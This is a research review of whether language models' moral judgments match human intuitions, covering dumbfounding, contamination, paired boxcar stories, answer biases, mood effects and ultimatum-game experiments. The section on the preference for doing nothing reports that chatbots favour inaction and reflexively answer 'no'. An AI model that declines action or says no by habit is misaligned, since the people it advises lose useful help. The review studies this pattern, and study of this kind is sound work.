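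Models can also exaggerate a preference they share with people. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* asked models whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident, and measured how much each feature of the people or animals involved changed the chance of being saved. Being human rather than an animal raised that chance by 0.6 when people chose and by more than 0.9 when GPT-4 chose. GPT-4 saved the humans almost every time, while people were much more willing to make exceptions.

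Ohio State University also reports that the two models used only 9 and 16 different scores for the 60 situations, while the human averages had 57 different values. Some of this difference is expected because an average over hundreds of people can fall anywhere on the scale, while a model tends to answer in round numbers. But the models also gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different, so their ratings cannot capture finer distinctions, such as whether eating a dead dog is worse than eating a dead goldfish.

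### Stories the models have already read

Models' training text probably includes writing about Julie and Mark and about the family that eats its dog. This contamination, the presence of a test or of writing about it in a model's training text, affects less famous stories too. The appendix of *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reprints moral foundations vignettes like the ones Kirgis used, with their ratings, so training on this paper exposes a model to some of the answers. For example, a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats gets 3.6, and a drunk old man who offers oral sex to anyone in a bar gets 3.4.

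Researchers can check for contamination by rewriting the stories. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 known moral scenarios and found that the models' answers matched people's less closely, though the size of the drop varied by model. If the models had judged the original scenarios as people do, their answers to the new versions should have matched people's about as closely as before.

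MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a similar result by Kilov and colleagues. On published vignettes, language models generally did better than ordinary people at moral reasoning, and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on four of five measures, including spotting the morally relevant features of a case and noticing when information was missing. The models lost this advantage on new scenarios in which the researchers buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. However, the new scenarios were also harder, so we can't attribute the whole drop to contamination.

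Irrelevant details matter in these tests because the usual vignettes make the taboo obvious, whereas in ordinary life it may be hidden in a technical question. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) tested models on the ethics of reproductive medicine and reports an answer that conflicted with the near-universal intuition against conception between immediate family members. The paper says such errors may be infrequent and suggests that they occur because models lack lived experience and moral feeling. A simpler possible explanation is that the model could condemn incest when asked about it but failed to recognise it among the medical details.

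Contamination should usually make models look more like people, since the published verdicts are people's, so it can explain agreement more easily than disagreement. If the models Kirgis tested had memorised the ratings for the moral foundations vignettes, they should have matched them, but they rated purity and loyalty violations as less serious than people did. In this respect, the differences Kirgis found are more trustworthy than the similarities.

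The famous taboo stories are less clear-cut, because psychologists have also published lenient judgments of them. A model trained on this literature will have learned both that most people condemn Julie and Mark and that many philosophers think they did nothing wrong. It could judge them slightly more leniently than the public does simply because academics write so much about these cases.

### Whose ratings are they?

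Whether a model is more lenient than people depends on which people it is compared with. When Royzman and colleagues gave 26 students at the University of Pennsylvania the story about a woman who cuts up an old flag to clean her bathroom, only 27% called it morally wrong and 4% thought she should be punished. They note that Haidt found similar views in the early 1990s among wealthier Philadelphians, who mostly accepted such acts if nobody was harmed. Poorer respondents, especially in Brazil, condemned them. A model that rates the act as acceptable would therefore be close to the Pennsylvania students but far more lenient than the poorer Brazilians.

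Some evidence suggests that models lean towards the students. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites an analysis of Delphi, an AI system trained on several collections of moral questions. Delphi's answers fitted liberal Western views and put personal autonomy above community and the sacred. The models in Kirgis's study differed from the American public in a similar direction, since American liberals also tend to care more about harm and fairness than about loyalty, authority and purity. These leanings could come from the people who write most online text, the raters who judge models' replies, or decisions by the companies.

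An average also hides disagreement. Suppose seven people in ten rate the wrongness of eating the dead dog 4 out of 4, and the other three rate it 0. The average is 2.8, so a model that always gives a 3 comes very close to it, even though nobody gave that rating. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites research that found too little variation in models' moral answers. A restaurant owner could use such a model to estimate roughly how the public would feel about a dish, but wouldn't learn that most people would be appalled and a minority would see no problem with it.

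### Can a model be dumbfounded?

When a user asks an assistant model why Julie and Mark were wrong, it can usually produce a reason, and then another if the user rejects the first. Its answers will rarely include the clearest sign of dumbfounding, an admission that it has no reason. But its reasons, like people's, may have had little influence on its verdict.

Models may be better at giving reasons partly because they have read more. If the categorisation account is right, people are dumbfounded because the taboo has kept them from discussing incest. A language model has read such discussions. For example, it may have read the philosopher Daniel Jacobson, who calls Julie and Mark's behaviour reckless, and argues that people would be less willing to donate their bodies to a lab if they knew that a researcher there had eaten part of one. A typical student in an interview has to come up with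 such arguments on the spot. The model's fluency is therefore weak evidence of how it reached its verdict.

If a model responds that it has no reasons, that would not settle the matter either. The published accounts of Haidt's interviews end with students saying they can't explain why but just know the act is wrong. A base model given the opening of such an interview could continue it with a puzzled student because these accounts usually end that way. An assistant model might drop its reasons because training has taught it to agree with users, much as Royzman's students dropped theirs to go along with the interviewer.

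The criteria that McHugh and colleagues used for people are more promising, because they don't depend on an admission from the model. Researchers could ask a model for its verdict and its reason, without offering a list of reasons, and then test whether it applies the reason to other cases. Suppose its reason for condemning Julie and Mark is that they put their relationship at risk. It should then be at least as critical of a brother and sister who invest their savings in a restaurant together, if it rates this as equally likely to end in a quarrel. If it is less critical of them, the risk to the relationship was not its whole reason.

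## Experiments that change one detail of a story

A model may match people's ratings of a story about incest or a dead dog because its training text describes how people rate such stories. A more demanding test uses two versions of a story that differ in one detail. Nobody tells the reader that the detail matters, and the question stays the same. If people judge the changed version more harshly, a model that shares their intuition should too.

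Comparing verdicts on two versions of a story avoids some of the problems with ratings. A model that is lenient about everything will be lenient about both versions, so the leniency mostly cancels out when researchers subtract one verdict from the other. The comparison also shows what a verdict depends on without relying on people's or models' stated reasons. This is useful for studying tacit intuitions, because a detail can affect people's verdicts without their noticing.

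Changing only one detail of a story is hard. If a writer turns a stranger into a brother, readers may also imagine a long acquaintance and upset parents. Researchers therefore write several pairs with different plots, hoping that the pairs share only the detail they are studying. With models, they also need to test a change that shouldn't matter, because Schröder and colleagues found that slight rewording could make models' answers less like people's. If renaming a character changes a model's verdict as much as changing the detail does, researchers have learned nothing about the detail.

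### Three principles behind people's verdicts

The best human baseline comes from *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006), which tested three principles. The action principle holds that causing harm is worse than allowing the same harm. The intention principle holds that harm is worse when it is used as a means to a goal than when it is only foreseen as a side effect. The contact principle holds that harm is worse when it involves touching the victim.

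Several of the stories concern a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of the boxcar, so that his body slows it. Frank pushes the man off by hand. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but lets him fall. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track, and the same lever happens to drop a man in front of it there. In every version, one man dies and five people live. Unlike Jeff, Evan causes the death by acting, and unlike Frank, he doesn't touch the man. He also needs the boxcar to hit the man, whereas Dennis's plan would work just as well if it missed.

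On a website, 332 people rated the acts in 18 pairs of stories, six pairs for each of three principles. The scale ran from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In 17 pairs, people judged one story significantly more harshly, as the principle predicted. The last pair differed in the same direction, but not significantly. Cushman and colleagues then showed participants some of the pairs side by side and asked them to explain why they had judged the two stories differently. Each person saw only pairs in which their own verdicts had followed the principle.

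| | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference between the two stories, in points | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Smallest and largest difference | 0.26 to 1.69 | 0.24 to 1.12 | 0.10 to 1.07 |
| Explanations that could account for the verdicts | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Explanations expressing uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Explanations denying any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |

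The percentages are shares of the 526 explanations, not of people, since each person could explain up to five pairs. Almost all the adequate explanations named the principle being tested.

People followed the intention principle but mostly couldn't state it. Some claimed to have clicked the wrong button. Others said they had assumed the victim would survive, although they had been told he wouldn't. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people invented some of these explanations on the spot. People could often identify the contact principle, but some then rejected it. One participant felt fooled because pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man.

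The principle about intention is therefore the closest of the three to a tacit intuition. It also seems to be widely shared. *A dissociation between moral judgments and justifications* (Hauser et al., 2007) reported that verdicts in a large online sample followed it, with little variation by gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion.

When two stories differ only in whether a death is a means or a side effect, people often can't state the intention principle behind their verdicts. In moral dumbfounding, by contrast, people can state a rule but can't justify it. Haidt's students couldn't explain why Julie and Mark were wrong, but they could say that siblings should not have sex. A language model may have the opposite difficulty from people judging the paired stories. Philosophers have written a great deal about the intention principle, which they call the doctrine of double effect, so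 a model can learn to recite it without its verdicts changing when a death turns from a means into a side effect.

A model may not need moral writing to learn the distinctions between acting and allowing and between means and side effects. Cushman and Young (2011) found that these distinctions also affect people's nonmoral judgments about events, and that this helps explain their effect on moral judgment. A model might therefore learn much of what it needs from ordinary sentences about what people caused and what they meant to do.

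### Early tests on models

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 62 moral stories from four psychology papers, with 25 human answers to each. In one story, an explosives expert sees a teenager about to set off a charge that would bring down a building on a crowd. The expert drops a cinder block on the teenager's head, which kills him and saves everyone else. Of the people asked, 72% said this was permissible.

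To measure the effect of a detail, Nie and colleagues subtracted the average approval for stories without it from the average for stories with it. People generally approve less when an act requires personal force, such as a push. Of the models, only ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed this pattern. People also tend to approve more of harm that is a side effect, but no model showed a clear preference for it.

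The second result is weaker than it sounds. In the experiment by Cushman and colleagues, the intention principle moved verdicts by only about half a point out of seven, and 62 stories may be too few to detect so small an effect. The groups of stories could also differ in other ways. Still, there was some evidence that models could recognise details without giving them the weight that people do. After a few examples, one of the older models correctly labelled the morally relevant details in a story 71% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing between two labels.

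*A moral Turing test* (2026) reports a more human-like result from two models of the same generation. Like people, they were more willing to endorse sacrificing someone in "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a trolley, than in "personal" ones, such as pushing a man in front of it. But the two kinds of dilemma differ in more than physical force, so a model could tell them apart by their plots and answer as people do without being sensitive to force itself.

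Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments originally run on people, this time using GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. GPT-4's answers were clearly the closest to people's, but how well the models matched people varied between experiments. Where people showed an effect, the models tended to show a larger one, partly because the models' answers varied less.

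Psychologists usually divide the difference in ratings between two versions of a story by the spread of the answers, so low variation inflates the effect. In the boxcar pair that tests intention, people's ratings differed by 0.50 points on average, and the spread of that difference from person to person was 1.68, which gives a standardised effect of about 0.3. If a model showed the same half-point difference but its answers had a spread of only 0.2, the standardised effect would be 2.5, and the model's intuition would wrongly appear far stronger than people's. Repeated answers from one model are also a poor substitute for answers from many people, because people differ in their upbringing and beliefs.

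### A preference for doing nothing

Nie and colleagues read only a small sample of the larger models' explanations, but noticed that the models tended to stay passive even when acting would save more people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) later tested this pattern directly in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, using four experiments on how models advise people facing moral dilemmas.

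*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments. The first compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample on 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide or report unethical practices at work. In these, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, as when a household decides whether to save water during a drought, and the models' answers were more altruistic than people's.

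People also judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) confirmed this in *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions*, which repeated a classic experiment with 313 participants. So the models seem to have the human intuition in an exaggerated form, as Almeida and colleagues found with other effects. But Cheung and colleagues also found that the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may say no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help.

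The second experiment, with 474 new participants, used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The models again showed both biases, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The results were the same in the third experiment, which used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum.

In the fourth experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version its developer trained as a chatbot showed both biases. The base model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier, one of the researchers, attributes the biases to the attempt to make the chatbot behave well. That is the most natural explanation, but the evidence comes from only one family of models. A base model whose answers were close to random would also show little bias, so the absence of bias doesn't by itself mean that a model has sound moral judgment.

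### How a habit of saying "no" can pass for an intuition

A model's tendency to answer "no" can look like a moral view. Suppose researchers ask a model many times whether it approves of reporting a colleague who fakes expenses, and 20% of its answers are "yes". On its own, this result could suggest a strong preference for loyalty. When they ask instead whether it opposes reporting the colleague, 30% of its answers are "yes", so 70% favour reporting. The average of 20% and 70% is 45%, which is close to neutral. The 50-point gap comes from the model's tendency to answer "no" to both questions.

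Comparing two versions of a story removes the effect of a habit of answering "no" only if "no" means the same thing in both versions. Suppose researchers ask whether Evan should pull his lever and whether Jeff should pull his. Answering "no" to both would spare the man on Evan's footbridge and let the man on Jeff's die. A model that always says "no" would therefore fit the action principle perfectly, whatever the stories said. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking whether it is permissible for Evan to pull his lever and for Jeff not to pull his, because "no" then condemns the harmful choice in both cases. Even then, a strong enough habit would produce "no" to both questions and hide any real difference between the cases.

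A model that answers "no" to a moral question may be rejecting the act, favouring the word "no", or choosing whichever option comes last in the prompt. To separate these explanations, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied the wording of the question, the order of the options and their labels across 20 moral dilemmas, and collected about 1.35 million answers from ten recent models.

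The largest bias was in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off. The results imply that when the prompt listed "yes" before "no", the model answered "no" about 95% of the time, averaged over questions about approving and opposing the same act, though fewer of its answers than planned were usable. Most of this bias came from a preference for the word "no", and some came from a preference for the second option. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters, the model showed no clear preference for rejecting things, so someone who had asked only the usual question would have mistaken a habit of saying "no" for moral disapproval.

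GPT-5.6 Luna had nearly the opposite problem. With its reasoning turned off, it showed almost no bias when the options were "yes" and "no", but when they were letters, it leaned towards the affirmative answer, whether the question was about approving or opposing. This bias measured 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Checking the model with reversed yes/no questions would therefore have missed it. Allowing models to reason reduced the biggest biases based on words and position, but it didn't remove every kind.

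These biases were strongest in dilemmas where a model was otherwise nearly undecided, and largely vanished where it had a clear view. This is a problem for research on tacit intuitions, because psychologists favor dilemmas that divide people and may be looking for an effect of half a point on a scale. A model's preference for a word can easily have a larger effect than the intuition.

Huang also found a simple remedy, which was to have models state in their own words what they would do and have a second model record which option they had chosen. Judges from two different model families both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the responses. When both scored a response, they agreed 99.3% of the time. The results also correlated well with the models' numerical ratings of the same acts, typically at 0.87.

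Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a related tendency to answer "no" to questions outside morality. Five models answered questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. On the English questions, GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times when the options had neutral labels like "valid" and "void". When Braun asked instead whether the first option was correct, it answered "no" 2,145 times. The other four models shifted in the same direction. People tend to do the opposite and agree with what a survey suggests.

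The counts don't support Braun's conclusion well that the models favour the word "no" regardless of what it means. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid. If the models favoured "no", they should have given this answer more often than they chose "valid" and its equivalents in the neutral version, but all five gave it less often. The results look more like a tendency to reject the statement in the question, or trouble with the word "disagree". Either would matter in a moral test. For example, a model that tends to reject statements will seem harsh when asked whether an act is acceptable and lenient when asked whether it is wrong.

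### Relevant details buried among irrelevant ones

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues compared models with people on published stories and on new, cluttered ones. They found that models can lose their lead on the cluttered stories.

There were 12 stories of each kind. Six models and a group of people wrote down which features of a story mattered morally, how much each mattered, and why. Nearly 600 other people compared the answers in pairs without being told who had written them. On the new stories, three of the six models were significantly worse than people at spotting the relevant features, and the other three were about as good.

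The differences were modest. The results imply that readers would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of features to the human one about 53% of the time for the published stories and 41% for the new ones. Once the models had identified some features, they were about as good as people at explaining why these mattered and at reaching a conclusion. Professional philosophers did no better than other people at any of these tasks.

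Several people answered each story, and the researchers used only the best response, so an average person might not have beaten any of the models. They selected the human answers this way in both experiments, so the selection doesn't explain the drop between them. But the new stories differed from the published ones in their plots and irrelevant details, and used less morally loaded language, so it is unclear which of these differences made the task harder. A cleaner test would take one story and add only the irrelevant material.

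### Bad smells and bad moods

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether passages meant to evoke a mood change models' answers to unrelated moral questions. They chose 30 short texts and 30 pictures that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They compared four models' answers with and without the texts placed before the questions.

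After an unpleasant passage, the models were less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. In the clear-cut cases, the largest drop was more than 30 percentage points, in Llama 3.2, a small model with three billion parameters. But this model also chose the moral action less often after pleasant and neutral passages, so much of the drop came from having any extra text. Compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones lowered the rate by about ten points at most.

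Three of the models also judged other people's conduct more harshly. Qwen3, another small model, called everyday acts wrong over 15 points more often after an unpleasant passage than after a neutral one. GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the study, didn't change its judgments of others significantly. Today's leading models may not react as the small ones did.

Psychologists have reported similar effects in people, particularly for disgust, but the evidence is disputed. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt found that disgust induced by hypnosis made moral judgments more severe. Shaw and colleagues cite later work in which a disgusting smell reduced support for gay marriage. In 2015, however, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the available experiments and found a very small average effect (0.11 standard deviations), which disappeared when they corrected for journals'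 preference for positive results. Several laboratories later jointly repeated a well-known experiment in which a bitter drink had made people's moral judgments harsher, and found no such effect in more than 1,000 participants.

If unrelated disgust barely affects people's judgments, a model that condemns others more after reading about a bad smell is not reproducing a human intuition. It may have learned how people in stories behave when they are in a bad mood. Some of the models' written reasoning supports this explanation. After a passage about a roommate who didn't value cleanliness, Qwen3's reasoning included the possibility that the experience had put the user in a bad mood and influenced the decision. It used the passage to predict what the user was likely to do, although the question was which action to choose. Asking the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help. Letting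 them reason first reduced the effect in clear-cut cases but didn't remove it.

The same explanation would account for why unpleasant passages made models judge others more strictly but make less moral choices themselves. A grumpy character in a novel might well complain about everyone else's manners and also refuse to help a neighbour, whereas disgust alone wouldn't obviously produce both effects.

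### The same stories in nine languages

Researchers can also keep a story the same and change the language. If living with corrupt officials changes how people see small bribes, their writing may reflect that experience even when they don't state it. Powdthavee (2026) tested whether models learn this from text in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* Six models rated the acceptability of acts such as bribery and tax evasion in nine languages, from Danish, spoken in a country with little corruption, to Bengali.

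Questions in the first study explicitly described the institutional problem, such as an informal payment to an official for a permit. The study collected 48,128 ratings and found none of the predicted differences between languages. Powdthavee suspected that post-training had taught the models to respond to words such as "official" with the same approved answer in every language. The second study therefore used 15 stories, each with one version that stated the institutional failure and one that left it unclear. Nine other stories were about private matters, such as deceiving a friend.

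Before collecting the data, Powdthavee recorded (preregistered) the main prediction that ratings would differ more between languages when the story left the failure unclear. When one detail of the same story was changed to make the failure unclear, ratings did differ slightly more, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). A second comparison found significantly larger differences between languages for the unclear stories than for the private ones (p = 0.007), but those were different stories.

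Differences between two languages' ratings also had no significant overall correlation with differences between their institutions (0.16). The correlation rose to 0.52 without Chinese, but Powdthavee excluded Chinese only after looking at the data. The exclusion has plausible justifications, for example content moderation in Chinese models, but a new study would have to confirm the result. GPT-4o also produced the version in each language, so some of the differences could come from its wording.

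Ratings of the stories about choosing between a relative and a better-qualified candidate varied least between languages. For two of these stories, the spread of average ratings across the nine languages was less than 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Powdthavee suggests that intuitions about favouring family are more stable across cultures. Post-training could also produce this uniformity if it taught the models one standard answer about nepotism.

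Changing one detail at a time could also show whether a model's judgment of incest depends only on kinship or also on whether the couple grew up together. Growing up together seems to have little effect on people's judgments, so researchers would need many human answers to show that a model had failed to learn it.

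## Bargaining games and the refusal of unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, unlike when judging a vignette, people have to give up money to express disapproval. One player, the proposer, receives a sum, say $10, and offers part of it to another player, the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; if not, neither gets anything.

*Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) summarises decades of experiments in which proposers tend to offer close to half the money and responders often reject low offers. If responders cared only about money, they would accept any offer above zero, and proposers who expected this would offer as little as possible.

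People often talk about fairness, and a responder who rejects $2 out of $10 will readily say that the offer was unfair. But people seldom say how much money they would give up to reject an unfair offer. Hardly anyone has written that they would give up $2 to stop a stranger from keeping $8, but would grudgingly accept $4. A model could learn from text that unfair offers are bad without learning which offers people would reject.

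### Whale hunters, children and monkeys

The offers people reject as unfair vary between societies. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies and published the combined results in 2005. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the pot among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders accepted almost every offer. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders turned down offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there puts a person in the giver's debt. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on working together. People didn't play as pure self-interest would predict in any of the 15 societies.

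Children refuse unequal splits from an early age, but at first only when they would get less. Peter Blake and Katherine McAuliffe (2011) let one child in each pair accept or reject a division of sweets that the experimenter had set. Children between four and seven often rejected a division that gave the other child more, but accepted one that gave themselves more. Eight-year-olds often rejected both. When the researchers and others repeated the test in seven societies, children came to refuse the smaller share in all seven, but the larger share in only three, and at a later age.

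Researchers disagree about whether other animals do anything similar. In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys often refused a piece of cucumber after seeing a neighbour get a grape for the same task. Critics replied that seeing a grape may make cucumber disappointing, even if no neighbour gets the grape. Chimpanzees in a simplified ultimatum game accepted nearly every offer above zero. A 2024 meta-analysis by Oded Ritov and colleagues found no evidence of inequity aversion in animals across experiments like the capuchin one.

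### A formula for inequity aversion

Inequity aversion is the willingness to give up money to avoid an unequal outcome. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for it in 1999:

utility = own payoff − α × (amount by which the other player is ahead) − β × (amount by which one is ahead oneself)

At most one of the two penalties applies at a time. The parameter α measures how strongly a player dislikes getting less than the other player, and β measures how bad the player feels about getting more. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) gives typical estimates for people of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β.

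Suppose the pot is 10 and the proposer offers *s*, less than half. The proposer keeps 10 − *s* and is ahead by 10 − 2*s*, so accepting is worth *s* − α(10 − 2*s*) to the responder. Rejecting is worth 0, because both players get nothing. The two are equal when *s* = 10α / (1 + 2α), which is the lowest acceptable offer. It is about 2.7 if α is 0.6 and 3.3 if α is 1.

| Offer | Proposer ahead by | Value of accepting, α = 0.6 | Value of accepting, α = 1 |
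|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −3.8 | −7 |
| 2 | 6 | −1.6 | −4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Both responders reject an offer of 2 and accept an offer of 4, but they disagree about 3. However large α is, the lowest acceptable offer stays below 5. The formula cannot explain the Au and Gnau who refused offers of more than half unless β is above 1, which would mean they would rather throw money away than be ahead.

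A more general weakness of the formula is that it includes only how much each person ends up with. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) gave proposers just two options, one of which was always to keep 8 and offer 2. When the other option was an even split, 44% of responders rejected the offer of 2. When the other option was to keep everything, only 9% did. The money was the same in both cases, so these responders were also reacting to what they inferred about the proposer from the offer.

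### How models play

Corazzini and colleagues estimated α and β for Google's small language model Gemma-7B. The model played both roles with pots from 2 to 10, and they repeated each setting 100 times. They calculated α from the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time, and β from its average offer. The model's α was 0.454, below the human range, and its β was 0.542, well above it. They conclude that the model shows less aversion than people do to being behind and more aversion to being ahead.

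The α of 0.454 is hard to reconcile with the model's play, since it accepted practically any positive offer. With that α and a pot of 10, it should have rejected anything below about 2.4. A responder who accepts 1 out of 10 must have an α of 0.125 or less. Small pots are less informative, since someone who accepts 1 out of 4 could have an α as high as 0.5. Offers were in whole numbers, so a model that accepts 1 from every pot may have no inequity aversion. Combining pots of different sizes could make it seem to have some.

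The average offer isn't enough to estimate β. A proposer may offer half because being ahead feels wrong or because a lower offer might be rejected, and the average is the same either way. Taken literally, a β above 0.5 means that the model would give away half even if the other player couldn't refuse. Researchers can test this directly with the dictator game, in which the other player must accept any offer.

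In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) assigned each player a greedy, fair or selfless character and tested all nine pairings with six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. They also varied how the models reasoned before acting, for instance by having them think about what the other player wanted. In total, they ran 2,700 games, each with a $10 pot.

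Two fair players always reached a deal, while two greedy ones did so 93.7% of the time. Greedy proposers described their opening strategy as greedy in 896 of 899 games, but on average they settled for 60 to 64% of the pot. The researchers expected a greedy person to ask for at least 70%. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because people who haggle usually end up with less than they first asked for, but the greedy models' opening demands were also below 70%. Yadav and colleagues suspect that post-training for cooperation made the models less greedy, and acknowledge that they had no base models to compare.

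These games provide little evidence about the refusal of unfair offers, because they lasted up to five rounds. A responder who rejected $2 in the first round lost nothing and might get $4 in the second, so someone who cared only about money could also reject the first offer.

### Sadness and disgust

Moods unrelated to the game can affect how often people reject offers. Katia Harlé and Alan Sanfey (2007) found that sad responders rejected unfair offers more often than others, and a later study found the same for disgust. *Sparks of Rationality* tested whether this also happens in open models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The pots ranged from $5 to $15, and the models faced every whole-dollar offer below half, for 47 splits in total. The game had one round and the model had to answer with a single word, so a rejection was final.

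The researchers induced each emotion either by describing it in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with it to the model's hidden states. In most models, both sadness and disgust raised the rejection rate. The clearest exception was Olmo3-7B Instruct, in which the shifts were weaker or went in the opposite direction.

The two methods produced different written reasoning. After an emotional prompt, the models calmly used the emotion as a premise, roughly "I feel this way, so I should choose that". Changing the hidden states made the reasoning itself sound emotional, which is harder to dismiss as following instructions. But with either method, as with the passages about bad smells, the models may only have been imitating how people in such moods behave in stories.

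Anger might be a more revealing test. Harlé and Sanfey reported in 2010 that rejections depend less on whether an emotion is unpleasant than on whether it makes people withdraw, as disgust does, or approach, as anger does. Most people would probably guess that angry responders reject the most, and a model that relied on the popular view of anger would guess the same. The human findings may also not hold up, just as the effect of disgust on moral judgment did not.

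### Playing and predicting

Larger and more recent models don't necessarily play more like people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) told 20 models that they were playing an economics game, asked for the lowest offer they would accept out of $100, and compared their answers with those of people who had played on MobLab, an online platform for such games. In a second task, each model first saw one person's choices in several other games, presented as its own past choices, and then answered the same question.

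The table shows, for some of the models, how far their answers were from people's. The distance is the average number of dollars by which a model's answers would have to shift to match the distribution of people's answers.

| Model | Playing with no history | After seeing a person's other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.4 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4 | 8.9 |
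| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.2 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.2 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Centaur | 5.7 | 7.6 |

The distances don't show whether the models asked for too much or too little. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 have exactly the same distance, which would make sense if all three kept giving the same answer. If that answer was $1, people's average would be about $33, which is also the threshold the formula gives for an α of 1. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the models played like textbook maximisers.

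GPT-5.6 Sol came very close to the human distribution once it had seen some human choices, so ignorance of how people behave does not explain its play. Part of the improvement is mechanical, because seeing a different person's history each time makes a model's answers vary, and varied answers fit a varied population better than one repeated number. But the models could also describe people's behaviour when asked directly. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to state the whole distribution of people's choices, its average distance from the real one across the benchmark's nine game roles was 6.5, compared with 24.9 when it played.

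By contrast, DeepSeek V3.2 and Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, were closest to people when they simply played, and slightly further away after seeing someone's choices. How human a model's play looks is therefore a poor guide to how well it can predict people.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares how well base models and their post-trained versions predict human decisions. In its bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round. The data include 1,788 decisions to accept or reject an offer, made by people who were not told that their opponents were language models. For each decision, the researchers recorded the probabilities that a model gave to "accept" and "reject", then measured how well these correlated with people's actual choices.

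The base model predicted people's behaviour better than its post-trained counterpart in 75 pairs of models, and the post-trained model did better in only 4. In the first round, however, the post-trained model did better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training pushes predictions towards behaviour that people approve of, which makes them accurate until players start to retaliate and hold grudges. The first round most resembles the ultimatum game, so these results give no reason to think that post-training makes models worse at predicting a single refusal. They also don't show how a base model would play the game itself.

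### A game the models already know

*Sparks of Rationality* raises the main doubt about its own result: the ultimatum game is so widely studied that training text probably describes how sadness and disgust affect it. The basic game is even better known, and a model can identify it from the sentence "If you reject, both receive $0" alone.

But the textbooks contain both the theoretical prediction that a responder should accept any positive offer and the experimental finding that people reject some. Contamination could therefore equally explain a model that accepts every offer and one that rejects $2. It would also explain why wording matters so much. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that models tend to reject low offers unless prompted to maximise their payoff, and that how closely they match people depends on the model and the prompt.

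A model that has read about a result doesn't always reproduce it. In another famous experiment, people ask more for a mug they own than they would pay for the same mug. Training text must describe this result many times, but *Sparks of Rationality* found the reverse in all the models it tested, which named lower prices as sellers than as buyers. The two tests aren't quite comparable, though, because the models answered the buying and selling questions separately, and a single question about the price of a mug doesn't look much like an experiment.

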